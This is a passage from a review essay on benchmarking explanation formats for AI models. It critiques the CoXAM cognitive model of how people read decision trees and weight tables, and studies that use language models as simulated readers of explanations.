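A strategy produces evidence for one label, which CoXAM turns into an answer and a response time. For the forward task, it does this with the drift diffusion model, which Krajbich (2026) compares to a tug-of-war in *The Drift Diffusion Model*. Noisy pieces of evidence pull a running total towards one answer or the other, and the person answers when the total reaches a boundary. Strong evidence makes choices quick and consistent, while a more distant boundary makes them slower but more accurate.

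If $v$ is the evidence for label 1, $b$ is the distance to the boundary and $c$ is the noise, then

$$P(\text{label 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv/c^2}}, \qquad \text{expected time} = \frac{b}{|v|}\tanh\Big(\frac{b|v|}{c^2}\Big).$$

Slides from Princeton University give equivalent formulas for error rate and decision time. The paper's notation is harder to follow. It uses $\kappa$ for both the retrieval threshold and the noise $c$, and $\zeta$ for both $c$ and the noise in memory, while its list of parameters calls $c$ by a third name, $\nu$. One consistent set is:

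| Symbol | Meaning | Source of its value |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | Retrieval threshold | Fitted to each person |
| $c$ | Noise in weighing evidence | Fitted to each person, forward task only |
| $\gamma$ | Cost of one second of thought | Fitted to each person |
| $\delta$ | How far an edit goes past the boundary | Fitted to each person, counterfactual task only |
| $v$ | Evidence | Calculated from the case and the explanation |
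| $b$ | Effort, or distance to the boundary | Chosen by the controller |

For approximate calculation, the evidence is the sum of the contributions divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is close to 1 or −1 if the features agree and close to 0 if they cancel out. Mental weighing uses the same formula, but with vague mental factors in place of the printed ones. Each mental factor starts at +1 or −1, matching the sign of the real factor, and the reader adjusts it after learning the AI's answer. For example, if on the first trial the reader is 60 per cent sure of label 1 and the AI chooses it, the mental factor for a feature with a value of 0.8 rises from 1 to about 1.28.

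For tree traversal, the evidence is the sum of the distances between the case's values and the thresholds on its path.

The drift diffusion model has described human choices well, but mostly on simpler tasks. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, lists among the model's assumptions that people respond quickly and decide in a single stage. CoXAM's strategies take about 8 to 12 simulated seconds and involve several steps. The formula is a reasonable way to make weak evidence produce more errors, but its success on fast tasks is not evidence that people read trees this way.

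### One wine in both formats

The wine from the earlier example has 13 per cent alcohol, a vinegar taint of 0.40 and sulphates of 0.77. The calculation below sets $b = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. Like CoXAM, it allows one second to read a number and two seconds for a step of arithmetic. Some of the paper's printed formulas would always favour label 1 or move an edit away from the threshold, so the signs here follow its verbal descriptions.

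| | Table, all features | Table, alcohol only | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10.40 − 2.00 + 1.54 − 8.50 = 1.44 | 10.40 − 8.50 = 1.90 | 13 > 11; 0.40 < 0.56; 0.77 > 0.5 |
| Evidence $v$ | 1.44 / 22.44 = 0.064 | 1.90 / 18.90 = 0.101 | 2.00 + 0.16 + 0.27 = 2.43 |
| Probability of "high" | 0.63 | 0.69 | above 0.99 |
| After random slips | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.975 |
| Reading and arithmetic, seconds | 19 | 7 | 6 |
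| Weighing the evidence, seconds | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The row for random slips reflects CoXAM's assumption that people answer at random on 5 per cent of trials. For this wine, the reader does better by looking only at alcohol and the fixed adjustment, because the other two features nearly cancel each other out but still take time to read. With the full table, doubling the effort $b$ would raise the probability of "high" from 0.63 to 0.74, but weighing the evidence would take 14.7 seconds instead of 3.9.

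The tree's large advantage comes partly from the formulas. Evidence from the table can never exceed 1, while evidence from the tree grows with every condition on the path and depends on the features' units. The paper does not mention rescaling the features, but dividing each distance by that feature's range in the study's tutorial would still give the tree 1.88. Adding the distances also hides the risk of error at a single condition. This wine is so close to the threshold for vinegar taint that a small memory error would send the reader down the wrong branch, but its high alcohol content makes the total large.

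This weakens the case that CoXAM puts the two formats on a common scale. Krajbich explains that multiplying the drift, boundary and noise by the same number leaves the drift diffusion model unchanged, so researchers have to fix one of the three. CoXAM in effect fixes the evidence, but on a different scale for each format. If someone reads only trees or only tables, the fitted noise can compensate for the difference in scale. For a fair comparison, the same virtual participant, with the same noise, has to read both.

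For the counterfactual task, inverse calculation picks a feature with a probability proportional to the size of its factor. That gives vinegar taint 64 per cent, sulphates 26 per cent and alcohol 10 per cent. The reader then changes the chosen feature just enough to bring the total past zero:

- Vinegar taint has to rise from 0.40 to just above 0.688.
- Alcohol has to fall from 13 to just below 11.2.
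- Sulphates would have to fall to just below 0.05, far outside the range in the study's tutorial.

With the tree, the reader can change the label by lowering sulphates to just below 0.5. The reader can also lower alcohol to just below 11, which moves the wine into the other half of the tree, where its label may or may not change. One student recalled a path there that also ended in Type 2.

### Choosing a strategy

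A reader who knows several strategies has to pick one. CoXAM does this with computational rationality, the theory that people make roughly the best use of their limited time, memory and attention. A poor shortcut can then be a sensible choice if it saves enough time. The value of a strategy is

$$V = U - \gamma T,$$

where $T$ is its expected time. In the forward task, $U$ is the probability of matching the AI's answer, and in the counterfactual task it is the probability that the edit flips the AI's output. In the wine example, $V$ is 0.39 for the full table, 0.57 for alcohol alone and 0.91 for the tree.

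The simulated reader can't know these values in advance, so a small neural network, the controller, learns by trial and error which choices tend to lead to a high $V$. It selects the strategy, the effort, the features to look at and, for a tree edit, the level of the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues first trained it on four other datasets to represent the experience that people bring to a new task.

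The choice depends heavily on $\gamma$. In the simulations of wines shown without an explanation, tree traversal was right 65.5 per cent of the time and took 8.3 seconds, while mental weighing was right 73.5 per cent of the time and took 11.0 seconds. On these averages, tree traversal is the better choice only for someone who would give up about three percentage points of accuracy to save one second. An online participant paid a flat fee might well do so, but a loan officer who has to answer for mistakes might not, so a ranking based on the values of $\gamma$ from an online study may not apply to loan officers.

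The times are rough because Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the model to people's answers, not to their response times. Response times would also help to interpret the human results. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) point out that a change meant to make a task harder may only make people settle for less evidence. If people score worse with one format, they may have understood it less well or just put less effort into it.

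### What people did with each format

The main study had 340 online participants with a median age of 36, each paid £7. Another 300 people, nearly half of those screened, failed the screening questions about the display and did not take part. Each participant saw either wines or mushrooms, with rules, weights or a hybrid that switched at random between the two. The trees had two or three levels and the tables had three or six factors.

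Each participant did 40 forward trials, some with the explanation and some without, and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then did 40 counterfactual trials without feedback. The explanation agreed with the AI on 90 per cent of the original cases, so a person who followed it perfectly would score about 90 per cent on the forward trials that showed it.

Rules suffered when people had to rely on memory. Forward accuracy fell from 78.7 to 63.9 per cent on mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 per cent on wines. With weights, there was no significant difference between the two kinds of trial. The significant differences between the formats were:

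| Task | Rules, % correct | Weights, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, forward, explanation in view | 78.7 | 65.6 |
| Wines, forward, from memory | 63.9 | 72.3 |
| Wines, counterfactual | 26.8 | 43.6 |

There was no significant difference between the formats on mushroom counterfactuals.

The drop for rules fits CoXAM's account of memory, in which a tree takes more recalls than a table. It also implies that a three-level tree should be harder to remember than a two-level one. Complexity had no significant effect on people, but with about 28 participants per group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not include complexity when comparing people with the model, so this prediction remains untested.

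"From memory" also has a narrow meaning here, because the explanation disappeared on some trials and came back on others. We can infer little from the results about what someone would remember a week later.

### A ranking that depends on the data

These results make it hard to say which format is better, because the answer depends on the choice of how many mushrooms, wines and edits to include. Averaging the three differences in the table puts weights ahead by 4.0 points, but without the counterfactual task, rules are ahead by 2.4 points.

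A common benchmark could still be useful if it ranked formats separately for each kind of task and data. A developer could then look up the conditions closest to her own, but she would need to know which properties of the data matter, and two datasets aren't enough to show that. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest two reasons why rules did well on mushrooms. The relationship between the features and the AI's output was less linear than for wines, and one of the mushroom trees had two fewer end points. Researchers could tell these reasons apart by giving a simulated reader trees of equal size for datasets that differ only in how linear that relationship is. This is probably the best use for a model like CoXAM, and it would give researchers a specific prediction to test on people.

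Bin Rawshan and colleagues also use the simulations to explain why people might read the same table differently for different data. On wines, mental weighing was right 73.3 per cent of the time and approximate calculation 48.1 per cent. On mushrooms, mental weighing was right 52.8 per cent of the time and approximate calculation 62.7 per cent. They attribute this reversal to the larger numbers in the wine task, which make mental arithmetic harder.

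That may be true of people, but it can't explain what happened in the simulation. The formula for evidence gives the same result if every contribution is ten times as large, and CoXAM allows two seconds for any calculation, whatever the numbers. A more likely cause is that contributions in the wine task often cancel out, as they do in the example, so the reader has only weak evidence and is close to guessing.

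### When the explanation causes the error

The largest difference between the formats was on wine counterfactuals, where people did much worse with rules. This looks like a failure to understand the tree. The simulations suggest another reading, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues checked each simulated edit against both the AI and the explanation. With the explanation in view, the results for wines were:

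| Strategy | Edit flips the AI, % | Edit flips the explanation's own prediction, % |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse calculation (weights) | 47.3 | 57.0 |
| Inverse mental weighing (weights) | 50.3 | 55.8 |
| Threshold crossing (rules) | 33.2 | 61.3 |
| Repeating an earlier edit | 20.9 | 31.4 |

The simulated readers of the tree did at least as well as those of the table when judged by the explanation they were reading. Many of the tree readers' edits failed because the AI's output did not change where the tree indicated it would. The researchers had made sure that the explanation matched the AI on 90 per cent of the original wines, but this doesn't guarantee a match on altered wines.

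The instructions probably made this worse by telling people to change the feature just enough to flip the AI's output. A tree shows an exact threshold, so a careful reader stops just past it, and the edit fails if the AI's boundary is slightly further away. People shown rules did make smaller changes than people shown weights. In the simulations, a larger margin $\delta$ improved accuracy with every strategy.

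The low score for rules still matters to a bank's client who wants to know what to change, since advice that doesn't work is useless to her. But the score combines two faults that need different remedies. If the tree copies the AI poorly near its thresholds, a better tutorial won't help. A benchmark should therefore report both columns.

The simulated readers also repeated earlier edits in about 43 per cent of counterfactual trials with rules because this strategy was quick, even though it was the least accurate. However, the controller records each strategy's success rate, while the human participants never learned whether their edits had worked. People may have repeated edits because they had no reason to think they were wrong.

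### How well the model fits

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted three settings to each person's 40 forward answers and then simulated the study. Human and simulated accuracy correlated at .91 across 12 conditions, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. That error is small compared with the differences between rules and weights, but the settings were fitted to the same people whose accuracy was simulated. The simulated readers in each condition also appear to have had the settings of the people in that condition. If so, the simulated rule readers and weight readers differed in more than the format, and the match does not show that CoXAM could have predicted the difference in accuracy between the formats.

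The paper compares CoXAM with simpler programs on individual answers. One follows the explanation (the tree or the linear model, as appropriate) with occasional slips. Another uses k-nearest neighbours (KNN). In the hybrid rows below, the explanation column shows the better of the tree and the linear model.

| Data and format | Explanation with slips, NLL / BIC | KNN, NLL / BIC | CoXAM, NLL / BIC |
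|---|---|---|---|
| Wines, rules | 26.8 / 57.3 | 29.7 / 66.8 | 18.9 / 48.8 |
| Wines, weights | 28.0 / 59.7 | 30.1 / 67.6 | 19.9 / 50.9 |
| Wines, hybrid | 26.2 / 56.1 | 29.9 / 67.2 | 20.2 / 51.5 |
| Mushrooms, rules | 21.7 / 47.1 | 24.0 / 55.4 | 20.7 / 52.5 |
| Mushrooms, weights | 37.0 / 77.7 | 28.1 / 63.6 | 21.5 / 54.1 |
| Mushrooms, hybrid | 29.7 / 63.1 | 27.2 / 61.8 | 20.8 / 52.7 |

CoXAM has the lowest NLL in every row, and gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 0.6 on a typical trial. Its results for the hybrid groups are the best evidence that one model can account for how people use both formats, because the same settings had to fit a person's answers with trees and with tables, and the fit was about as good as for people who saw only one format. The evidence would be stronger if settings fitted to a person's answers with the table could predict that person's answers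 with the tree.

For mushrooms with rules, a plain decision tree has a better BIC than CoXAM by 5.4 points. The BIC penalty is 3.7 points for the tree's one parameter and 11.1 for CoXAM's three, while CoXAM's NLL is only 1.0 lower. With an explanation in view, people also did best in this condition. If most people simply follow the tree and sometimes slip, a detailed model of memory and effort can explain little more than the tree does.

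People in this group got about 71 per cent right, averaging the trials with and without the tree. If there were equal numbers of both kinds of trial, a program given only each person's overall accuracy would have an average BIC of at most 51.6, which is also better than CoXAM's.

Some of the other comparisons are too easy. The linear model has an NLL of 37.0 on mushrooms, worse than the 27.7 that random guessing gives over 40 trials. Its one parameter blends its predictions with random guessing, so a well-chosen blend could never do worse than guessing alone. CoXAM beats random guessing on BIC in all six rows, by 1 to 7 points.

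### The missing penalty in the counterfactual results

The model fit the counterfactual task less closely, with a correlation of .72 and a typical error of 5.5 percentage points. For individual trials, Bin Rawshan and colleagues looked at which of the six features a person chose to edit. Their main baseline picks features in proportion to their average SHAP scores, which measure how much each feature affects the AI's predictions overall.

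CoXAM has the better reported BIC in all six combinations of data and format. But each of its BIC values is exactly twice its NLL, so they include no penalty for its three fitted parameters. The right-hand columns below show a recalculation, not in the paper, that adds $\ln 40 = 3.69$ for each parameter.

| Data and format | SHAP baseline, BIC | CoXAM, published BIC | CoXAM, three parameters | CoXAM, two parameters |
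|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wines, rules | 84.2 | 71.2 | 82.3 | 78.6 |
| Wines, weights | 112.6 | 103.6 | 114.7 | 111.0 |
| Wines, hybrid | 106.4 | 90.0 | 101.1 | 97.4 |
| Mushrooms, rules | 100.4 | 91.6 | 102.7 | 99.0 |
| Mushrooms, weights | 110.2 | 101.2 | 112.3 | 108.6 |
| Mushrooms, hybrid | 102.0 | 93.2 | 104.3 | 100.6 |

With the full penalty, CoXAM falls behind the SHAP baseline in four of the six rows. This penalty may be too harsh, because the fitting procedure minimised the sum of two errors, one for the choice of feature and one for the size of the edit, rather than the error in the choice alone. The margin $\delta$ also mainly affects the size of the edit. If the penalty leaves out $\delta$, CoXAM is ahead in every row, but by less than two points in four of them.

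The SHAP baseline doesn't model memory, strategies or effort, and it doesn't use the explanation. Its results are still close to CoXAM's, which suggests that much of people's choice of what to edit depends on which features matter to the AI, whatever the format. The results on this task don't yet show that modelling the reader adds much.

### Which formats it covers

CoXAM covers decision trees and linear factors. Bin Rawshan and colleagues consider rule lists (where the reader goes through conditions in order until one applies) and sets of separate rules covered too, because a program can translate them all into a common logical form. The wine tree, for example, becomes a list of complete paths, such as "alcohol above 11 and vinegar taint below 0.56 and sulphates above 0.5", any of which is enough for a high grade. The translation discards the layout, so a tree and a rule list with the same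 logic would get the same score, even if people found one much easier to read. Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that a future model would have to account for this.

Other formats need new parts:

| Format | What the reader model would need |
|---|---|
| Curves, as in a GAM | Memory for the shape of a curve, perhaps as short straight pieces around typical examples |
| Equations | A model of how people learn mathematical functions |
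| Examples and prototypes | Stored cases and a rule for judging similarity |
| Charts of any kind | A model of where people look and what they take in |
| Saliency maps and concepts | A way to recognise objects or ideas in an image, with some uncertainty |
| Written rationales | A way to turn sentences into features and rules |

CoAX already has stored cases and a similarity rule, and it takes as input the local scores that CoXAM's study left out. But the two programs have different memories and strategies, so their results are not comparable. Comparing SHAP with a decision tree would require a combined model and new data from people who had used both.

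According to Bin Rawshan and colleagues, the reader of a saliency map first works out what the highlighted regions show and then reasons about it. CoXAM could handle only the reasoning. Written rationales raise a similar problem, and the team suggests that a language model could translate the text into features and rules for CoXAM to store. The translation would remove vague wording and long sentences before the text reached the simulated reader, and these may be exactly what makes a rationale hard to follow.

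## Language models as stand-in readers

A language model can read a written rationale as it stands, including any vague wording and long sentences. It can also read any other explanation that someone can put into text, such as a list of feature scores or the conditions of a decision tree. That makes it an obvious candidate for reading every format with a single program, which neither CoAX nor CoXAM can do.

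### How automated simulatability works

In automated simulatability, a language model takes the human reader's place in a simulation task. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used it to compare explanations of text classifiers, one of which sorted short biographies into ten professions. Each test has three phases:

1. *Introduction.* The prompt describes the task and lists the ten professions. It may also contain a global explanation of how the classifier works.
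2. *Learning.* The prompt shows 20 biographies with the profession that the classifier chose for each. It may add a local explanation of each choice.
3. *Evaluation.* The language model reads 20 new biographies without explanations and predicts the classifier's choices.

The score is forward accuracy. To find out what an explanation adds, the researchers run the same prompt without it and compare the two scores. Like Hase and Bansal, they don't provide explanations for the test items.

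Participants in Hase and Bansal's test worked from memory, but a language model still has all 20 examples in its prompt when it makes its predictions. Its results therefore can't show which explanations people would forget.

### ConSim's ranking

ConSim compares concept-based explanations. A classifier turns the text into a long list of numbers just before it chooses a class, and these numbers mean little to a person. An extraction method finds recurring patterns in the numbers and treats each pattern as a concept. The prompt describes a concept by the five words that activate it most, and uses plus and minus signs to mark how much it counts for or against each class. In one of the paper's example prompts, the top words for a concept include "surgeon", "neurosurgery" and "surgery", and the concept has a plus sign for the class "surgeon".

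Poché and colleagues chose the signs because they worked better in early trials than numbers or words such as "high" and "low". That is sensible if the aim is to help a language model, but the resulting layout may not suit people.

The study tested five methods for extracting concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) describes each text as a sum of concepts in positive amounts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that uses only a few concepts at a time. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent patterns. Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) keep as much information as possible in a few patterns. One baseline treated the classifier's individual neurons as concepts, and another gave no explanation.

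To combine the results, the researchers borrowed a voting rule. Each combination of dataset, classifier, prompt type and other settings counts as a voter that prefers whichever method scored higher. A method's rank depends on how many of the others it beats or ties with in these pairwise votes. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the reader, the ranks were:

| Method | All settings | Biographies | IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
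|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAE | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| ICA | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Neurons as concepts | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| SVD | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

On a smaller set of tests with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, NMF also ranked first, and the bottom three were PCA, SVD and giving no explanation. The study covered 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, a scale that would not be feasible with human participants.

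The ranking looks less impressive on the IMDB film reviews, where only NMF did better than "no explanation". Ranks also don't show the size of a difference, since a method that wins most of its comparisons by one percentage point gets the same rank as one that wins them by ten.

Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself, without using the concepts, because explanations made no clear difference to the scores when the prompt used the real class names. They therefore ran further tests with anonymous labels, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example, and explanations then clearly improved the scores.

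ConSim also concedes that nobody has shown that people would produce the same ranking. Its evidence that language models can approximate people comes from *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024). ConSim describes those results as highly correlated with human performance, but the 2024 study reports matching conclusions and squared errors, not correlations.

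### A human study replayed with language models

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne (2023) with language models as the participants. The experiment compared causal explanations of an app's decisions, which give the reason for a decision, with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different one. Some participants read about drivers who might be over the alcohol limit, and others about unfamiliar chemicals that might be unsafe. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were in 16 cases, predicted the app's decision in 16 new ones, and said how confident they were.

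For each of the three tasks (predictions, helpfulness and confidence), the analysis tested whether the subject mattered, whether the type of explanation mattered, and whether the two interacted, which gave nine conclusions to reproduce. The best of the seven language models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, each reproduced six. Qwen reproduced all three conclusions about predictions and three of the six about helpfulness and confidence. Confidence was the hardest task for all the models.

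Matching six out of nine conclusions is weak evidence. If each conclusion were a coin toss, a model would match at least six about 25 per cent of the time, and at least one of seven independent models would do so 87 per cent of the time. The real odds of a lucky match are probably lower, because a match also depended on the direction of the difference. But nine conclusions from one experiment are too few to show how far to trust a language model on another experiment. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues point out that the models' training data may also have included Celar and Byrne's paper.

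The replay was also better at reproducing averages than differences between people. Averaging several runs of a model for each simulated participant improved agreement with the human study in 11 of 14 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other three. Repeated runs of a language model, unlike the virtual participants in CoAX, differ mainly by chance, and there is no reason to expect this variation to resemble the differences between people.

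Helpfulness and confidence ratings have no right answer, so a language model's ratings can only be checked against human ratings. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compares the two for explanations of recommendations, using ratings from 14 language models on six dimensions of quality and human ratings of a subset of the explanations.

### High scores without an explanation

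Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the ConSim experiments with different classifiers, more datasets and new readers. The ranking was broadly the same, with SAE, ICA and a variant of NMF above no explanation, and PCA and SVD again near the bottom. They then extended the test to feature attributions and written rationales, and examined what the readers were doing.

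The language model readers scored above 0.7 on several datasets even when their prompt contained only the task and the class names. They could not learn anything about the classifier from this prompt, because it included no examples, explanations or classifier predictions.

To see why that is surprising, suppose that a reader matches the classifier on a share $a$ of the texts that the classifier got right, and on a share $b$ of those it got wrong. The researchers used equal numbers of both, so

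$$\text{score} = \frac{a + b}{2}.$$

A reader who always gives the true label has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and scores 0.5. A score of 0.7 requires $b$ to be at least 0.4, even when $a = 1$. The readers must therefore have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions.

This is probably because the same texts are difficult for both the readers and the classifier. If a surgeon's biography mentions a clinic and insurance plans but no operations, both may well choose "physician". The reader then gets credit for predicting the classifier's answer, although the reader only classified the text and made the same mistake.

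People do something similar. The table applies the formula to the results of the 2022 saliency map experiment:

| Reader | Match where the AI was right, % | Match where the AI was wrong, % | Score on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true label | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| People without a saliency map | 86 | 33 | 0.60 |
| People with a saliency map | 83 | 47 | 0.65 |
| Minimum needed for 0.7 with a perfect match where the AI was right | 100 | 40 | 0.70 |

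People therefore rely on their own judgement too, as language models do. For a benchmark, an explanation should change a language model's judgement as much as it would change a person's. In the saliency map experiment, the explanation added about 5 points on this scale for people, although they could see the map for the image they were judging. For three of the four language models, concept explanations added only one to three points. Rationales did not reliably help any of the four, and attributions significantly helped only one, Qwen-3.5-9B.

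Poché and colleagues propose that the readers mostly solve the classification task themselves and that explanations change little. Several other results fit this:

- On average, the different prompts led to the same answer for 77 to 90 per cent of the texts, even when one of the two prompts contained only the class names.
- On IMDB film reviews, readers with only the class names gave the true label over 90 per cent of the time, but matched the classifier on only about half the reviews.
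- For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, SAE described dentists with words like "dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's main concept for dentists was about professors and scholarship, with a note that it counted against the class. Both methods scored 0.712.
- Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions with easily confused labels such as "anger" and "annoyance", where the readers did less well on their own.

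One version of the prompt included an instruction to reproduce the classifier's output even when the readers disagreed with it, but this didn't solve the problem, and scores generally went down.

These results could mean that the readers ignored the explanations, or that the explanations contained little they could use. In the second case, a careful human reader might not have gained much either. Giving the readers a deliberately false explanation would help distinguish these possibilities. If their predictions stayed the same, the readers were probably not using the explanation.

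### Explanations that only name the class

With anonymous labels such as "Class_0", a reader can no longer answer from general knowledge alone, because the task description doesn't define them. But the reader can sometimes learn what the labels mean from the explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a fake method that uses only the class names as concepts. Its explanation for Class_0 is just "surgeon", with no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

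The fake method did no better than no explanation when the real class names were shown, but it beat every genuine concept method when they were hidden. On average, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than SAE, the best genuine method. SAE therefore scored about 0.116 higher than no explanation, and some or all of that gain may also have come from helping the reader work out the labels.

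In ConSim's example prompt, nine of the ten professions have an associated concept whose top words include the profession's name, such as "dentist" or "attorney". The exception is "physician", whose concepts include "medicine" and "doctors". If the class names were hidden, a reader could still fill in nearly all of them.

The concepts may still be accurate. A classifier may respond to the word "dentist", and a person would want to know that. But the score can't distinguish an explanation that describes the classifier from one that only restates the labels in other words. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fix this, because synonyms would still identify the classes. The fake saliency method that displays people's average drawing for the AI's answer would exploit the Bayesian reader model in much the same way.

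### Choosing a language model as the reader

The fourth reader, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the opposite pattern. It did best with examples and no explanations, and all five kinds of explanation prompt lowered its average score, four of them significantly. Poché and colleagues note that one could dismiss its results because it was the weakest of the four models.

That would be reasonable for measuring how much information an explanation contains, but it is harder to justify if the reader stands for a person. Extra information can confuse people too, as Chen and colleagues' pilot studies showed. Without human data on the same prompts, nobody can tell which of the four readers was most like a person. A less capable model can match people better than a more capable one. In the replay of Celar and Byrne's experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 agreed with people better than the 70-billion-parameter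 version.

Poché and colleagues recommend using several language models, reporting the results for each, and preferring the more capable ones. Reporting separate results for several models would have exposed the disagreement over Llama-3.1-8B, but the preference for more capable models needs support from human data.

They also recommend including a baseline that leaks the labels, choosing new or difficult tasks that a reader can't solve from general knowledge, and running enough repetitions to report effect sizes and significance. The last recommendation matters when ranking familiar methods. On this benchmark, LIME came first among ten attribution methods with Qwen-3.5-9B, but its average lead over the others was only 0.001 to 0.004. None of the 45 pairwise differences was significant, including the one between LIME and KernelSHAP.

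Another recommendation is to include more of the classifier's mistakes. If 80 per cent of the test items are mistakes, a reader who always gives the true label scores only 0.2. With two classes, however, a reader who notices in the learning phase that the classifier is usually wrong can score 0.8 by always giving the opposite of the true label. The method is therefore safer with three or more classes.

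All four readers had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning step. A stronger model might use the explanations better, or it might classify the texts so well on its own that the explanations would help even less.

### Attributions and rationales in the same test

The main advantage of using a language model as the reader is that it can compare explanation formats. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares formats for explaining three language models that answer questions about a short passage. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, acted as the reader. Given a question, the explained model's answer and an explanation, it predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. Hong and Roth call this counterfactual simulation, although, unlike the CoXAM study, it doesn't involve editing an input.

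Some explanations were feature attributions put into words. An attribution method found the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced the answer, and a template turned it into a statement such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'". A language model also rewrote the attributions in more fluent English. The other explanations were rationales written by the explained model, which either reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

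The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions. The last column shows the results of repeating the test for Llama with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Llama, read by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
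| The same sentence plus its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Fluent rewrite of the attribution | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning ranked first with both readers. The justifications are also rationales, but they did worse than the influential sentences, so these results don't show that rationales are generally better than attributions. The gain from an influential sentence also depends heavily on the reader, falling from 16.9 points with GPT-5-mini to 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1.

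There is a further problem with what the readers could see. Hong and Roth's description of the method gives the reader the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the questions, the answer and the explanation. If those were the prompts they used, an explanation could help simply by passing on facts from the passage. Two of their own checks suggest that this happened:

- A randomly chosen sentence from the passage still improved predictions of Llama's answers by 4.5 points.
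- Step-by-step reasoning from one model also helped to predict the answers of another. On average it added 21.5 points for the model that wrote it and 19.6 for the other two.

About nine tenths of the gain from reasoning therefore had little to do with the particular model. Hong and Roth also conclude that the gain comes mainly from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model. In a benchmark of explanations, only the model-specific part counts as understanding the AI.

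In another test, a small language model learned to imitate the explained model's answers, either with or without its explanations. At test time, the small model could read the passage but not the explanation. Training on step-by-step reasoning improved its imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3. Training on the most influential sentence made no difference for Mistral and slightly lowered the score for Llama. This kind of explanation may therefore have worked well with GPT-5-mini because the reader had it at test time.

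The facts an explanation passes on can't account for all of its effect, though. The third row of the table contains the same sentence as the second, with the top word added, yet it helped GPT-5-mini only about half as much with Llama's answers. Something in the layout or the extra word must have made the explanation less helpful. No people took part, so it is unknown whether a person would be affected the same way, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely such scores match human understanding.

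The study also shows the limits of reading every format as text. People usually see feature attributions as highlighted words or bars, and can take in several at a glance. When a template turns the attributions into sentences, the test no longer compares the formats people would use.

### Whether a language model is a cognitive model

The language models in these studies, unlike cognitive models, were not built to simulate a person's mental steps and limits. In the CoXAM paper, Bin Rawshan and colleagues group language models with other approaches that capture people's behaviour but often neglect the thinking behind it. They say that programs trained on large datasets to imitate people typically have no explicit representation of that thinking.

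An experimenter can make CoXAM more forgetful by raising its retrieval threshold, and see whether its performance drops more with trees than with tables. A language model has no such setting. The experimenter could write in the prompt that the reader has a poor memory, but this may not work, since the instruction to imitate the classifier failed. She could also delete parts of the explanation, but then she would have to decide what people forget, which is what she wanted the model to predict.

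A cognitive model's explicit mental parts, however, are useful only if they are the right ones. CoXAM's parts did little to improve predictions of which feature people would edit. A language model that predicted people's answers more accurately would be the better benchmark, even if nobody could explain how it made its predictions.

A benchmark needs a reader that makes the mistakes people make, but general-purpose language models learn mostly to give good answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present *Centaur*, which they call a foundation model of human cognition. They further trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to predict people's choices in Psych-101, a collection of data from psychological experiments. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

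*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions what Centaur's success means. It acknowledges that Centaur appears to predict the decisions of some Psych-101 participants well, and that it does remarkably well on a set of tests its creators call the "cognitive decathlon". The paper describes the inference behind Centaur as going from the model's replication of people's behaviour to some underlying similarity between the model and the mechanisms of human thought. It argues that anyone who evaluates a fine-tuned model on such experiments must examine the training data carefully.

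That advice applies to explanations as well. A model trained on many experiments may predict a new one well because it resembles the old ones. Before using Centaur as a benchmark, researchers would need to show that it can predict how people respond to displays unlike any in its training data.

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues, Poché and colleagues, and Hong and Roth used general-purpose language models, not Centaur, to read explanations. The CoXAM study would be a good place to try Centaur. A researcher could write out each participant's 40 forward trials as text, including the tree or the table, and record the probability Centaur gives to each of the participant's answers. If Centaur had a lower NLL than CoXAM without being fitted to those participants, then predicting individual answers on that task would not require explicit memories and strategies.

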